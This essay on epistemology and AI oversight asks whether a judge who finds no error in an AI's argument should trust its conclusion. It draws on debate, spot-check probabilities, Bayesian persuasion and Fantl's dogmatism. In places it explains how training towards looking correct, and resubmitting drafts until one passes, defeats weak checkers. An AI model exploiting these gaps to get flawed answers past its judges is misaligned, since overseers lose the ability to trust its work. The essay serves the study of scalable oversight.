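# Does finding no errors in a persuasive argument justify trusting its conclusion?

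## The judge's problem and the inference in question

A woman with an undergraduate degree in mathematics gives an AI model a problem that she has tried and failed to solve. The model returns an answer with a 40-step derivation. She can follow 28 of the steps, and she checks by hand that they are correct. The other twelve either use a theorem she doesn't know or skip algebra she can't fill in, but nothing in them looks wrong to her. She has to decide whether to believe the answer, and her only evidence is that she looked for a mistake and found none.

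How far that entitles her to believe the answer is a question for epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief. It has also become a practical question in AI safety, because many people are now in her position. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) write in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that language models increasingly give users arguments the users could not have produced, and reading such an argument does not by itself settle whether to accept it.

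In software, the problem is mostly the volume of code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They found that output is growing in leading open-source AI projects, while human review comments per line of code are falling. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They argue that people may lose track of AI-written code long before any of it is too hard for an expert to understand.

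In mathematics, arguments are hard to check as well as numerous. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI warned in its notes to the release, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the results without such a certificate "could have issues". Finding those issues takes people a long time. *Danus* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for mathematical research, reports that experts typically needed a week or two to check what the system had produced in a day or two. One of the system's theorems rests on 664 supporting facts, in chains up to 54 deep.

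Mathematicians have long faced a milder version of this problem. They can't personally verify every result they build on, so they tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A manuscript that a model has just written doesn't come from a person they know or a journal they trust.

AI safety researchers study the general problem as scalable oversight, which covers methods for a weaker judge to supervise a more capable AI. The judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides whether to accept the AI's answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judges are people who rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind of output they approve. If a rater approves a wrong solution because she could not find the error, she also rewards the model for writing that way. For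 this reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats getting a reliable reward from a less capable supervisor as a central challenge of the field.

The woman with the 40 steps is the judge in a consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer, the judge may question it, and nobody argues the other side. Zhang and colleagues point out that most people who review a model's answer are in this position. In a debate, two AIs argue against each other before the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates made human judges more accurate, but consultancies did not.

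A judge with little time may spot-check an argument by inspecting only a few of its steps. Zhang and colleagues describe a conference organiser who tests one randomly drawn requirement of a schedule. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, the organiser catches it with probability at least 1/J. By the same arithmetic, if one of 40 steps is bad, a random draw of ten will include it one time in four. These odds hold only if the draw is random. The woman in the example chose the steps she understood, so she would have missed an error among the other twelve however carefully she worked.

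### The debate proposal of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced debate as a method of oversight in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They started from the limits of training on human ratings. A person who could not program a robot to do a backflip can still recognize a good one, so her ratings can train the robot. But the answer to a hard question may have a flaw too subtle for her to detect. One could train a system to point out flaws as well as give answers, but an alleged flaw may itself be mistaken. Someone then has to point out that mistake to her, and this objection may also be wrong. Irving and colleagues proposed having two agents argue this out in front of her.

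In the game, two AI agents see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each agent for winning. After training, users can take an agent's answer without holding a debate.

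Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. After Bob's opening, the judge might have thought Bali was obviously right because she had forgotten about passports. After Alice's objection, she might have settled on Alaska because she did not know about the expedited service. Both times, she could truthfully have said that she saw nothing wrong with the argument in front of her. Irving and colleagues therefore let the debate run until an agent resigns because it believes that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, rather than stopping when the judge feels able to decide.

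To win, an agent needs to expose a flaw in only one of its opponent's arguments, whereas human debating contests penalise a speaker who leaves any argument unanswered. Needing only one flaw keeps debates short. The full case for an answer is a tree of claims resting on subclaims, far too large to read. If the claim at the top is false and its subclaims would together establish it, at least one subclaim is also false. The opponent names that subclaim, the debate moves down to it, and this repeats until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

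Counting primes illustrates the mechanism. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to about a million, and the judge can't count them. Alice must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, Bob again picks a wrong part, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has to do only some addition and subtraction and one primality test, and she will catch a false total as long as Bob always picks a wrong part.

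The one-flaw rule fits less well for arguments that pool many weak pieces of evidence, because such an argument can lose one piece and still be good. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that this needs to be tested in experiments, because people often judge probabilistic arguments badly.

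The proposal came with a theorem about an idealised debate. The judge is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. If only one AI presents an answer and a supporting argument, the program can handle problems in the class NP, where a "yes" has a proof short enough to check quickly. With two debaters and a polynomial number of rounds, every problem in the class PSPACE has a judge program before which the debater with the right answer can always win. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took, such as working out perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit. Researchers believe it is much larger than NP.

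A perfect debater finds a winning objection whenever one exists, so the judge can safely take its silence as proof that there is none. Real debaters can miss objections, and later work on debate found obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as only analogies. In practice, they wrote, the method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which may hold in some settings and fail in others. They also asked whether an agent might make a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw, without the other agent pointing it out. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) is similarly cautious, calling it "tempting" to conclude from the theorem that a human judge could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems.

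### The no-flaw rule as an argument

The lone reader of a derivation and the judge at the end of a debate can both fall back on the same rule: accept a conclusion if a search of its argument turns up no error. Call this the no-flaw rule. Written out as an argument, it runs:

1. The judge searched the argument and found no error.
2. Had there been an error that mattered, the search would probably have found it.
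3. An argument with true premises and no such error has a true conclusion.

So the conclusion is probably true.

Some researchers openly adopt a version of the rule. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) wanted to rank AI models on mathematical questions too hard for people to grade. They count an answer as correct if no rival model can prove an error in it to the satisfaction of an adjudicator, because confirming that a 50-page proof is valid throughout may be beyond anyone available, while checking one alleged error is often manageable. They acknowledge that an answer that has "survived scrutiny" in this way may still be wrong. A stronger critic, or an adjudicator with more time, might have exposed an error.

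The judge knows premise 1 from having done the search, but "found no error" can cover two different results. The woman in the example checked 28 steps and found them right, but she could not check the other 12. The no-flaw rule, applied loosely, counts those 12 as passed. Marro and colleagues use a stricter protocol, under which an answer also fails if a critic shows that crucial steps are missing or too vague to check with reasonable effort.

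Premise 3 is close to a truth of logic, at least for arguments that claim to prove their conclusions. (An argument from evidence can be faultless and still leave its conclusion only likely.) But in practice, the conclusion also has to be the one the judge asked about, because a perfect proof of a slightly different statement doesn't answer the original question. Four days after the OpenAI release, when Leech and colleagues wrote about it, nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in the Lean certificates matched the original problems.

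The errors that matter need careful definition, because readers easily confuse an invalid step, a false premise and a false conclusion. An invalid step does not follow from what came before. "The square of an odd number is odd; 9 is odd; so 9 is the square of an odd number" contains one, since the same reasoning would show that 15 is the square of an odd number. Yet both premises and the conclusion are true. Valid reasoning from a false premise can reach a true or a false conclusion. From "every prime number is odd" it follows validly that 7 is odd, which is true, and that 2 is odd, which is false. Whether a conclusion is false does not depend on the argument given for it.

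If an argument's premises are true and every step is valid, its conclusion is true. Any argument for a false conclusion must therefore contain a false premise or an invalid step, but a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the three were withdrawn over a sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The error invalidated the proofs but did not show that the theorems were false, and someone may yet prove them another way. Fourteen other proofs also contained errors, by the count of Leech and colleagues, but these could be repaired, and the proofs stayed in the collection.

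A judge who applies the no-flaw rule therefore needs to catch only the errors that were necessary to make a false conclusion look proved. Most of the dispute concerns premise 2, the claim that she probably would have caught them. Rereading the argument will not settle this, because her chances depend on her skill, her time and the length of the argument, and she can hardly estimate them from the errors she did not see. Zhang and colleagues count a passed check as evidence only if it had a known chance of exposing a fault, however the model chose to answer. Someone who has read 40 steps and felt no objection does not know that chance, unlike the organiser who draws a requirement at random.

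Whether finding no errors justifies trusting the conclusion also depends on how the argument was produced. A colleague's honest mistakes occur regardless of what a particular reader is good at noticing. According to *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), when a language model produces something resembling a proof, people often cannot tell whether an error in it is an honest mistake, a shallow imitation of reasoning, or the result of optimisation towards looking correct. In the last case, training has already removed many of the errors that judges notice, so the remaining errors are disproportionately ones that judges miss.

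## What a failed search for errors is worth as evidence

When the judge finds no errors, how much more she should believe the conclusion depends on two probabilities. Her detection rate, d, is the chance that she finds an error when she checks an argument for a false conclusion. The second, f, is the chance that she finds fault with an argument for a true conclusion, either because she misreads a good step or because she catches a real slip that doesn't affect the result.

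If the conclusion is true, she finds no error with probability 1 − f. If it is false, she finds none with probability 1 − d. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio of "no error found":

(1 − f) / (1 − d)

By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, she should multiply her earlier odds on the conclusion by this ratio. Suppose she starts at even odds and f is 0.1. If d is 0.9, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and her confidence in the conclusion rises from 50% to 90%. If d is 0.3, the ratio is about 1.29 and her confidence rises only to 56%. If d is 0.1, the ratio is 1 and her confidence should not change, even if she spent a week searching. The last column below gives the result for a judge who starts by thinking the conclusion unlikely, as she might with an alleged solution to a famous problem.

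| Detection rate (f = 0.1) | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90 | 99% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.29 | 56% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 50% | 10% |

If d is smaller than f, finding no errors should lower her belief. That could happen to a judge who checks less carefully when the prose is polished and finds fault mainly with clumsy, honest work.

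The judge with d = 0.3 learns more from finding an error than from finding none. She finds errors in 30% of arguments for false conclusions and 10% of arguments for true ones, a ratio of 3 to 1, so when she finds one, her confidence in the conclusion drops from 50% to 25%.

Elliott Sober (2009), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, used the same kind of ratio to test the slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. His main example is the failure to find a fossil intermediate between two living species. If finding one would be evidence that the species share an ancestor, failing to find one must count at least a little against it, because whenever an observation would raise the probability of a hypothesis, its absence must lower it. But the failure counts for very little, because few animals leave fossils and people have dug up only some of those, so the intermediate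 would probably be missing even if the ancestor had existed.

The judge's case has the same structure. Finding no error is some evidence for the conclusion as long as d exceeds f, but the no-flaw rule requires strong evidence, so d has to be high.

Retractions in science give an idea of how much a weak search for errors can miss. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites a study of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers. Journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but the study estimated that the rate would have been between 100 and 1,000 in 100,000 if every journal had received as much scrutiny as the top ones. On those figures, most of the papers that deserved retraction remained unretracted because nobody had checked them closely enough. The paper also mentions binary search, an elementary way of finding an item in a sorted list. A bug in the version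 in Java's standard libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only in searches of very large lists.

### Spot-checks and long chains

In a long argument, the detection rate depends on how many steps the judge inspects and how many of them are bad. Say that m of the n steps are bad, that she draws k steps at random, and that she recognises a bad step whenever she draws one. Then, approximately,

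d = 1 − (1 − m/n)^k

If one step in a 200-step argument is bad, a reader who checks ten steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Even if she never faults a good step, finding no errors raises her confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to only 51%. To have a 90% chance of finding the bad step, she would have to check 180 of the 200.

Now suppose that any argument for the false conclusion must get at least a tenth of its steps wrong. Thirty random checks would catch a bad step about 96% of the time. The rate would be the same for an argument with 200,000 steps, because only the proportion of bad steps matters.

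Whether spot-checks work depends on how many errors it takes to make a false conclusion look proved. In a mathematical proof, one false lemma can be enough. An average of thousands of measurements is usually safer, since moving it far takes either many bad entries or a few extreme ones that stand out. Some debate rules built on random sampling are designed so that a false conclusion always requires many errors.

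The formula also assumes that the judge recognises every bad step she checks. If she recognises each one only half the time, her chance of catching at least one in 30 checks falls from 96% to 79%. Even the 79% figure assumes that her chance of recognising one bad step is independent of whether she recognises the others. If the bad steps all repeat one mistake that she doesn't know is a mistake, she will miss every one, however many steps she checks.

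Statisticians have a rule for estimating how common something could be when it hasn't been observed. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. If the complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n. By the same rule, a judge who draws 60 steps at random and finds them all correct can put the share of bad steps below about 5%. That may be enough for an estimate that pools many pieces of data, but it's much less help with the theorem mentioned earlier, which rests on 664 supporting facts. After the same check, about 30 of those facts could still be false, and one might be enough to invalidate the proof.

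A proof of this kind is a conjunctive argument, which fails if any one of its steps is false. Small doubts therefore accumulate, even if the judge reads every step. Suppose she is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps. The probability that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, she would have to be 99.9% sure of each step. With 664 steps, even 99.9% confidence in each would leave her only 51% sure of the whole.

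If the steps aren't independent, her confidence in the whole argument could be anywhere from 0 to about 99%. If all her doubts come from one lemma that every step uses, the steps are either all right or all wrong, and she can be about 99% sure of the whole. If instead she knows that exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong but has no idea which, she is still 99% sure of each step but certain that the argument fails. Without independence, the 37% holds only if "99% sure" means 99% sure of a step given that all the earlier ones are right. Ord and colleagues multiply conditional probabilities of this kind for a scientific argument: the chance that its background theory is adequate, then the chance that its model is adequate if the theory is, then the chance that the calculations are correct.

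The 37% is the chance that the argument is sound, and the conclusion may be true even if the argument is not. Ord and colleagues connect the two with a standard formula, where X is the claim and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

If the judge thinks a sound proof makes the conclusion certain and a flawed one leaves it at even odds, her confidence in the conclusion should be 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5, or about 68%.

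Ord and colleagues intended the formula for reports about catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. For that reader, the probability of disaster is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The same limit applies to a proof. A proof is meant to make its conclusion certain, but a reader who isn't certain of the proof can be certain of the conclusion only if she has other grounds for it.

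A second argument for the same conclusion could be another reason to trust it. Ord and colleagues point out that two independent arguments are less likely to both be flawed than either one is alone. If they each have a 37% chance of being sound, there is a 60% chance that at least one is.

### An author who can try again

A second argument helps the judge only if she knows about the arguments that failed her check. Suppose an author wants her to accept a claim, drafts 20 arguments for it, tries each on a copy of her check, and submits one that passes.

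Let d be 0.9 and f be 0.1, as before. If the claim is false, each draft has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%, so the author gets the false claim through about 88% of the time. A true claim gets through almost every time. With n independent drafts, the likelihood ratio becomes

(1 − f^n) / (1 − d^n)

For 20 drafts this ratio is about 1.14, so the judge's belief should rise only from 50% to about 53%. The same check raised it to 90% with a single draft and would raise it to 71% with five. To get back to 90% against 20 drafts, she would need a detection rate of 99.4%. She may not be able to tell from the submitted argument which situation she is in, because it would look the same whether it was the author's first draft or the only one of 20 that passed her check.

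The 88% assumes that the drafts pass or fail independently. They won't if the judge can test the claim directly, for instance by trying a formula on a few numbers, because one counterexample rules out every draft. This dependence helps the judge. In the extreme case, all 20 drafts pass or fail together, so a false claim gets through 10% of the time and the ratio is 9 again.

Agreement among several checkers is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A model picked at random from the eight accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.84. A majority vote over nine such verdicts accepted 95.5% of the correct answers and 53.4% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.79, so acceptance by the majority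 was slightly weaker evidence that an answer was correct than acceptance by a single model.

The reason is that the same wrong answers kept fooling different models. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight models. If the models had erred independently at their average rate, only about 15% would have. Voting did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where combining nine verdicts led to accepting a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones. Anyone who wants a second opinion should therefore find out whether the second reader tends to miss the same things they do.

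Repeated attempts weaken the evidence from a passed check less when the author isn't committed to one answer. Programmers often have a model write solutions to a problem until one passes a set of tests, and each solution may be right or wrong. If half of the model's solutions are right, and the tests pass 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, the first solution to pass has a 90% chance of being right, however many failed before it. The author with 20 drafts was different because every draft argued for the same claim, whether or not it was true.

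But extra attempts don't push the figure above 90% either. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that a checker which sometimes passes wrong answers limits accuracy, however much computing is used. They also found that problems which take more attempts tend to be harder, so a solution that passes after many failures is more likely to be wrong. When they penalized each accepted wrong solution, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computing. Knowing the number of earlier attempts therefore helps the judge in both settings.

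### Reports from an interested party

Economists have studied how much a decision maker can learn from someone who wants a particular decision. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 30% and will convict if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but the law requires him to report the full result.

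Because 70% of defendants are innocent, an investigation that always revealed the truth would get the prosecutor convictions in 30% of cases. He does better with one that incriminates all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. An incriminating result then has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which raises the judge's probability of guilt to 50%, the level at which she convicts. She convicts in 60% of cases, even though she knows how many defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

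She has made no mistake in her reasoning. When she convicts, the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and when she acquits, the defendant is certainly innocent. Her average belief in guilt across all cases is still 30%, as it must be for anyone who updates by Bayes' theorem. The prosecutor benefits from choosing a test with a detection rate of four-sevenths, which is about as weak as he can make it and still persuade her to convict.

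The report still informs the judge because she knows how the investigation works and the prosecutor can't hide or distort the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this a key assumption of their model. But the reader of an AI's derivation usually doesn't know how often she catches errors in arguments like this one and can't see what the model left out.

In other economic models, an informant can leave things out, but whatever he reports can be verified. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. A wary customer wonders what the charts the salesman didn't bring would have shown. In the simplest version, furnaces come in grades from 1 to 10, and the salesman can prove a grade or say nothing. If buyers took silence as a sign of average quality, sellers of grades 6 to 10 would all prove their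 grades. Buyers would then take silence to mean a grade from 1 to 5, so sellers of 4s and 5s would prove theirs too, and so on down the scale. In the end, only the worst furnace is sold without proof, and a buyer who assumes the worst of silence learns the grade of every furnace.

This works only if the buyer knows what the seller could have proved. If an AI model gives a written derivation but no computer-checkable version, it may have tried to produce one and failed, or nobody may have asked for one. A judge who can't tell which of these happened has little reason to treat the omission as evidence against the derivation.

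*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when competition among informants helps a decision maker. It finds that competition may be unnecessary if she thinks strategically and already knows what matters and what each party wants. If she is naive or poorly informed, competition alone is not generally enough to protect her, but she can know less and be less strategic if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a separate paper on competition between persuaders, Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the central result, that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some informant wants it known.

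This gives some support for preferring debate to consultancy. When an AI defends a false answer in a debate, its opponent tries to show the judge that the answer is false, whereas a judge in a consultancy has to be suspicious without any help. But the result assumes that the opponent can prove the answer is false. If the opponent only suspects an error somewhere in 200 steps, it has nothing the judge can verify.

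In the laboratory, people are less suspicious than these models require. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders chose whether to reveal private information. They revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their guesses.

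### Measuring the detection rate

To use the no-flaw rule, a judge needs to know her detection rate on arguments like the one in front of her. She can measure it if someone gives her a set of arguments, some for conclusions known from another source to be true and some for conclusions known to be false. She checks them as she normally would, and the results give estimates of d and f.

The set has to be fairly large. By the surgeons' rule, if she catches an error in every one of 60 arguments for false conclusions, her miss rate is probably below 5%. Against an author with 20 drafts, she would need a 99.4% detection rate, and to show that she has it she would have to check about 500 such arguments without a miss.

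The arguments should also come from the same author, because a check that catches one author's errors may miss another's. Iyengar looked at programs that 17 models had written for HumanEval, a set of coding tasks. The original tests served as the check, and a more thorough set of tests established which programs were correct. The original tests caught 98.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early open model, but 69% of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI. Iyengar concludes that a checker must be measured again whenever the author changes.

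Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives, which is compatible with Iyengar's figures. They measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar's figures are the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a weak model solves 10% of tasks, a strong one solves 90%, and every correct program passes. With the two pass rates above, a passing program is right 88% of the time if the weak model wrote it and 97% if the strong one did. The strong model's program deserves more trust, but most of that trust comes from the model's record of being right. Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is right by about 67 for the weak model and by only about 3 for the strong one. A judge who attributes her success with a strong model to her own checking may therefore greatly overestimate what the checking contributed.

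On the GPQA science questions, the language-model judges' error rates also varied with the difficulty of the question. Using one average error rate for all questions, Iyengar forecast that nine verdicts instead of one would raise the share of questions answered correctly by 10 points in a test with 64 candidate answers per question. The actual gain was 4.8 points. An average error rate across easy and hard arguments can likewise mislead a judge about the hard ones.

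The rate at which a reader misses errors is most difficult to measure for hard arguments. To measure it, she needs arguments whose conclusions someone has already settled by other means. For a problem that no person has solved, she has to use a rate from easier problems and assume that the errors in the new argument are no harder to see.

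## May one reject a conclusion whose argument one cannot fault?

People often disbelieve a conclusion even though they can't say what is wrong with the argument for it. The no-flaw rule would forbid this, since they looked for an error and found none. Whether they are being reasonable depends mostly on what they knew beforehand. A reader may already have good grounds for thinking the conclusion false, as anyone reading a proof that nothing moves does. Or she may have no view of her own, like the woman with the 40-step derivation, who had tried and failed to solve the problem. Philosophers have written mainly about readers with prior grounds, and only some of their arguments help a reader who has none.

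### Zeno's paradox and a proof that 1 = 2

Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, argued that motion is impossible. To cross a room, a walker must first get halfway, then cover half of the remaining distance, then half of what remains after that, and so on without end. She would have to complete infinitely many journeys one after another. Zeno concluded that since nobody can do that, nobody can cross a room.

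A well-known piece of school algebra seems to prove that 1 = 2. Let a and b be the same number, other than zero. Then:

1. a² = ab
2. a² − b² = ab − b²
3. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)
4. a + b = b
5. 2b = b, since a and b are equal
6. 2 = 1

Line 4 comes from dividing both sides of line 3 by a − b, which is zero, and division by zero is not allowed. A reader who has forgotten this may find nothing wrong, but she shouldn't wonder whether 1 = 2. Likewise, nobody needed the modern theory of infinite sums, in which ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to 1, to know that people cross rooms. In the algebra, knowing that the conclusion is false even helps her find the error. If she substitutes 1 for both a and b, line 3 becomes 0 = 0 and line 4 becomes 2 = 1, so the mistake must be in the step between them.

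The British philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics in much the same way. If an argument is valid, its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false, so a reader who accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion has to give up one of those beliefs. A sceptic might argue that Moore didn't know he had a hand. Moore thought it more certain that he had one than that any of the argument's premises was true, so he gave up a premise, without caring much which. A reader of Zeno can likewise be surer that she crossed the room this morning than that nobody can complete infinitely many journeys.

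The Moorean reply depends on comparing the support for an argument's premises with the support for denying its conclusion. Someone who merely dislikes the conclusion can give the same reply, but it is a bad reason to reject the argument if the premises have more support.

### Fantl's case for dogmatism

Hardly anyone believes Zeno's conclusion. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) that people may also reject conclusions on controversial subjects, such as vaccines, climate change and the existence of God, even when they cannot fault the arguments.

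He calls an argument apparently flawless if a reader has understood it, has spent a reasonable time on it, finds every step compelling and has at most a vague hunch about where it might go wrong. He focuses on arguments that would convince many people even if they had all of the reader's evidence. That condition excludes some easy cases. A murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon may have no idea how they got there, but she remembers committing the crime, and the people who would now think her innocent lack that evidence.

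Fantl defends what he calls forward-looking dogmatism, the view that a person can meet an apparently flawless argument against something she knows, keep her full confidence, and still know it. John Stuart Mill, in a passage Fantl quotes, says instead that someone who cannot refute the opposing reasons should suspend judgment.

Fantl's argument runs:

1. If a layperson knows some controversial claim, there could easily be an apparently flawless argument against it.
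2. If there could easily be such an argument, then actually meeting one will sometimes make no difference to whether she knows the claim.
3. Laypeople do know some controversial claims, and by a comfortable margin.

So sometimes a layperson knows a controversial claim despite having met an apparently flawless argument against it.

Fantl calls premise 1 the Principle of Modesty, meaning modesty about one's ability to find flaws. Clever people want to win controversies, and many of their arguments use methods that a layperson can't assess, so she should expect to miss the flaws in some of them. Fantl takes the idea from Thomas Kelly, who thinks a failed search for flaws needs explaining. Perhaps the argument has no flaw, or perhaps the reader couldn't see it. If the second explanation is better, she should keep her original view.

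Premise 2 rests on the fact that unsurprising evidence is weak. If she already knew that arguments of this kind probably existed, she learns little by finding one. For premise 3, Fantl points out that laypeople have very strong support for many beliefs outside their expertise, such as that the earth goes round the sun. Controversy counts against a belief, but he notes that even philosophers who think disagreement should lower confidence usually look for ways to let people keep some controversial beliefs.

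### Why it can help to know less

Fantl uses Bayes' theorem to work out how far an apparently flawless argument should move a reader. He calls an argument misleading if its conclusion is false. If a novice would find misleading arguments of some kind flawless as often as sound ones, finding one flawless should not change her confidence that its conclusion is false. A better judge should become less confident, though only slightly if her case against the conclusion was very strong. Suppose a reader is nine times as likely to find a sound argument flawless as a misleading one. If she began 99.9% sure that the conclusion was false, she should still be 99.1% sure, but if she began 90% sure, she should drop to 50%.

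According to what Fantl calls the Novice Knowledge Principle, a reader can often still know something after encountering an apparently flawless argument against it, if the argument uses kinds of evidence or methods that she lacks the background to assess. This is less likely for an expert, because she would probably have noticed a flaw if there were one.

The novice must still be able to assess the evidence for her own belief. Suppose she trusts climate scientists' agreement that people are warming the climate, and then reads a technical argument that they aren't. She can't judge the physics, but Fantl thinks ordinary life has taught her to weigh what experts tell her. If she could assess neither side, both arguments would look good to her and she would have no reason to prefer her own.

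As Fantl admits, the principle doesn't cover the proof that 1 = 2. Most readers are comfortable with elementary algebra, so they might well be surprised to miss an error in the proof. He adds that even the world's greatest mathematician could be stumped by a new proof that 1 = 0 and would not have to become less confident that the proof was wrong. She can stay confident because the case against the conclusion is so strong. Her skill may make her failure to find the error surprising, but that surprise is far too small to matter against such a strong case. The same goes for Zeno's argument, whether or not the reader knows any mathematics.

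### The dogmatism paradox

Allowing people to dismiss arguments they know to be misleading seems to allow far too much. Gilbert Harman published this paradox in 1973, though philosophers usually credit it to Saul Kripke. Suppose Ann knows that Tom stole a book. If he did, any evidence that he didn't is misleading. Ann can work this out in advance, and she should disregard evidence she knows is misleading, so it seems she can ignore any alibi or witness in Tom's favor that turns up later.

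The standard answer is that Ann may stop knowing that Tom stole the book when a witness says that Tom was abroad that week. She then no longer knows that the witness is misleading, so she can't dismiss him on that ground. In Harman's words, "getting that further evidence can change what I know."

Fantl accepts this answer but thinks it applies mainly to surprising evidence. In his example, a surgeon has told a patient that a bone in her wrist is fractured. In a second doctor's office she sees her X-ray, with the bone circled and a note that reads "No visible fracture", and she can't see one either. Fantl agrees that she no longer knows the bone is broken, because she wouldn't expect such an X-ray to exist if it were. This holds even though she isn't trained to read X-rays, so the Novice Knowledge Principle might seem to let her ignore it. But if she had been certain beforehand that her employer's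 doctor would produce something convincing, true or not, he says that finding it should not make her less confident.

Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, writes that people should sometimes disregard an argument because they know its conclusion is false. Most philosophers want to avoid this view, but Fantl accepts it for cases where people keep their knowledge despite the argument. He therefore disagrees with defenders of the standard answer about how often a reader loses her knowledge when she meets an argument she can't fault.

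### The critics

The *Précis* was part of a symposium on the book in *Dialogue*. Ballantyne (2024), in *Introduction to a Symposium on The Limitations of the Open Mind*, sums up his own objection that Fantl's defence of amateurs fails if the amateurs reflect on their situation. An amateur who can't fault an argument may realise that an expert in her place would have to become less confident. It seems odd that she can stay confident only because she knows less.

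Fantl replies that she can instead reason that the argument was bound to look good to her, since she doesn't really understand it. She still knows that its conclusion is false, so she can presume that an expert would find the flaw. But if she learns that an expert tried and failed to find it, she has new evidence and may no longer know that the conclusion is false.

That last concession considerably limits the view. When a layperson's belief rests on what experts say, as with beliefs about the climate, she may hold on to it only as long as she has reason to think that people who understand the opposing argument better than she does can answer it.

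Ballantyne also doubts that amateurs can rely on a claim just because it seems obvious to them, since they haven't seen enough of the evidence to train their sense of what is obvious. Fantl answers that nobody needs to be a moral philosopher to know that some acts are horribly wrong, and that amateurs often have grounds other than obviousness. His first answer is more convincing when the question is about cruelty than when it is about statistics.

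A more general worry is that people can use the view to hold on to errors as well as knowledge. A man who wrongly believes that a vaccine causes autism may read a careful study that shows otherwise and find no fault in it. He can tell himself that he knows the truth, that he is no statistician, and that clever people can make anything look proved. Fantl's principle doesn't apply to him, because he doesn't know what he thinks he knows. But he can't see that, and to him his reasoning looks the same as that of someone who is right.

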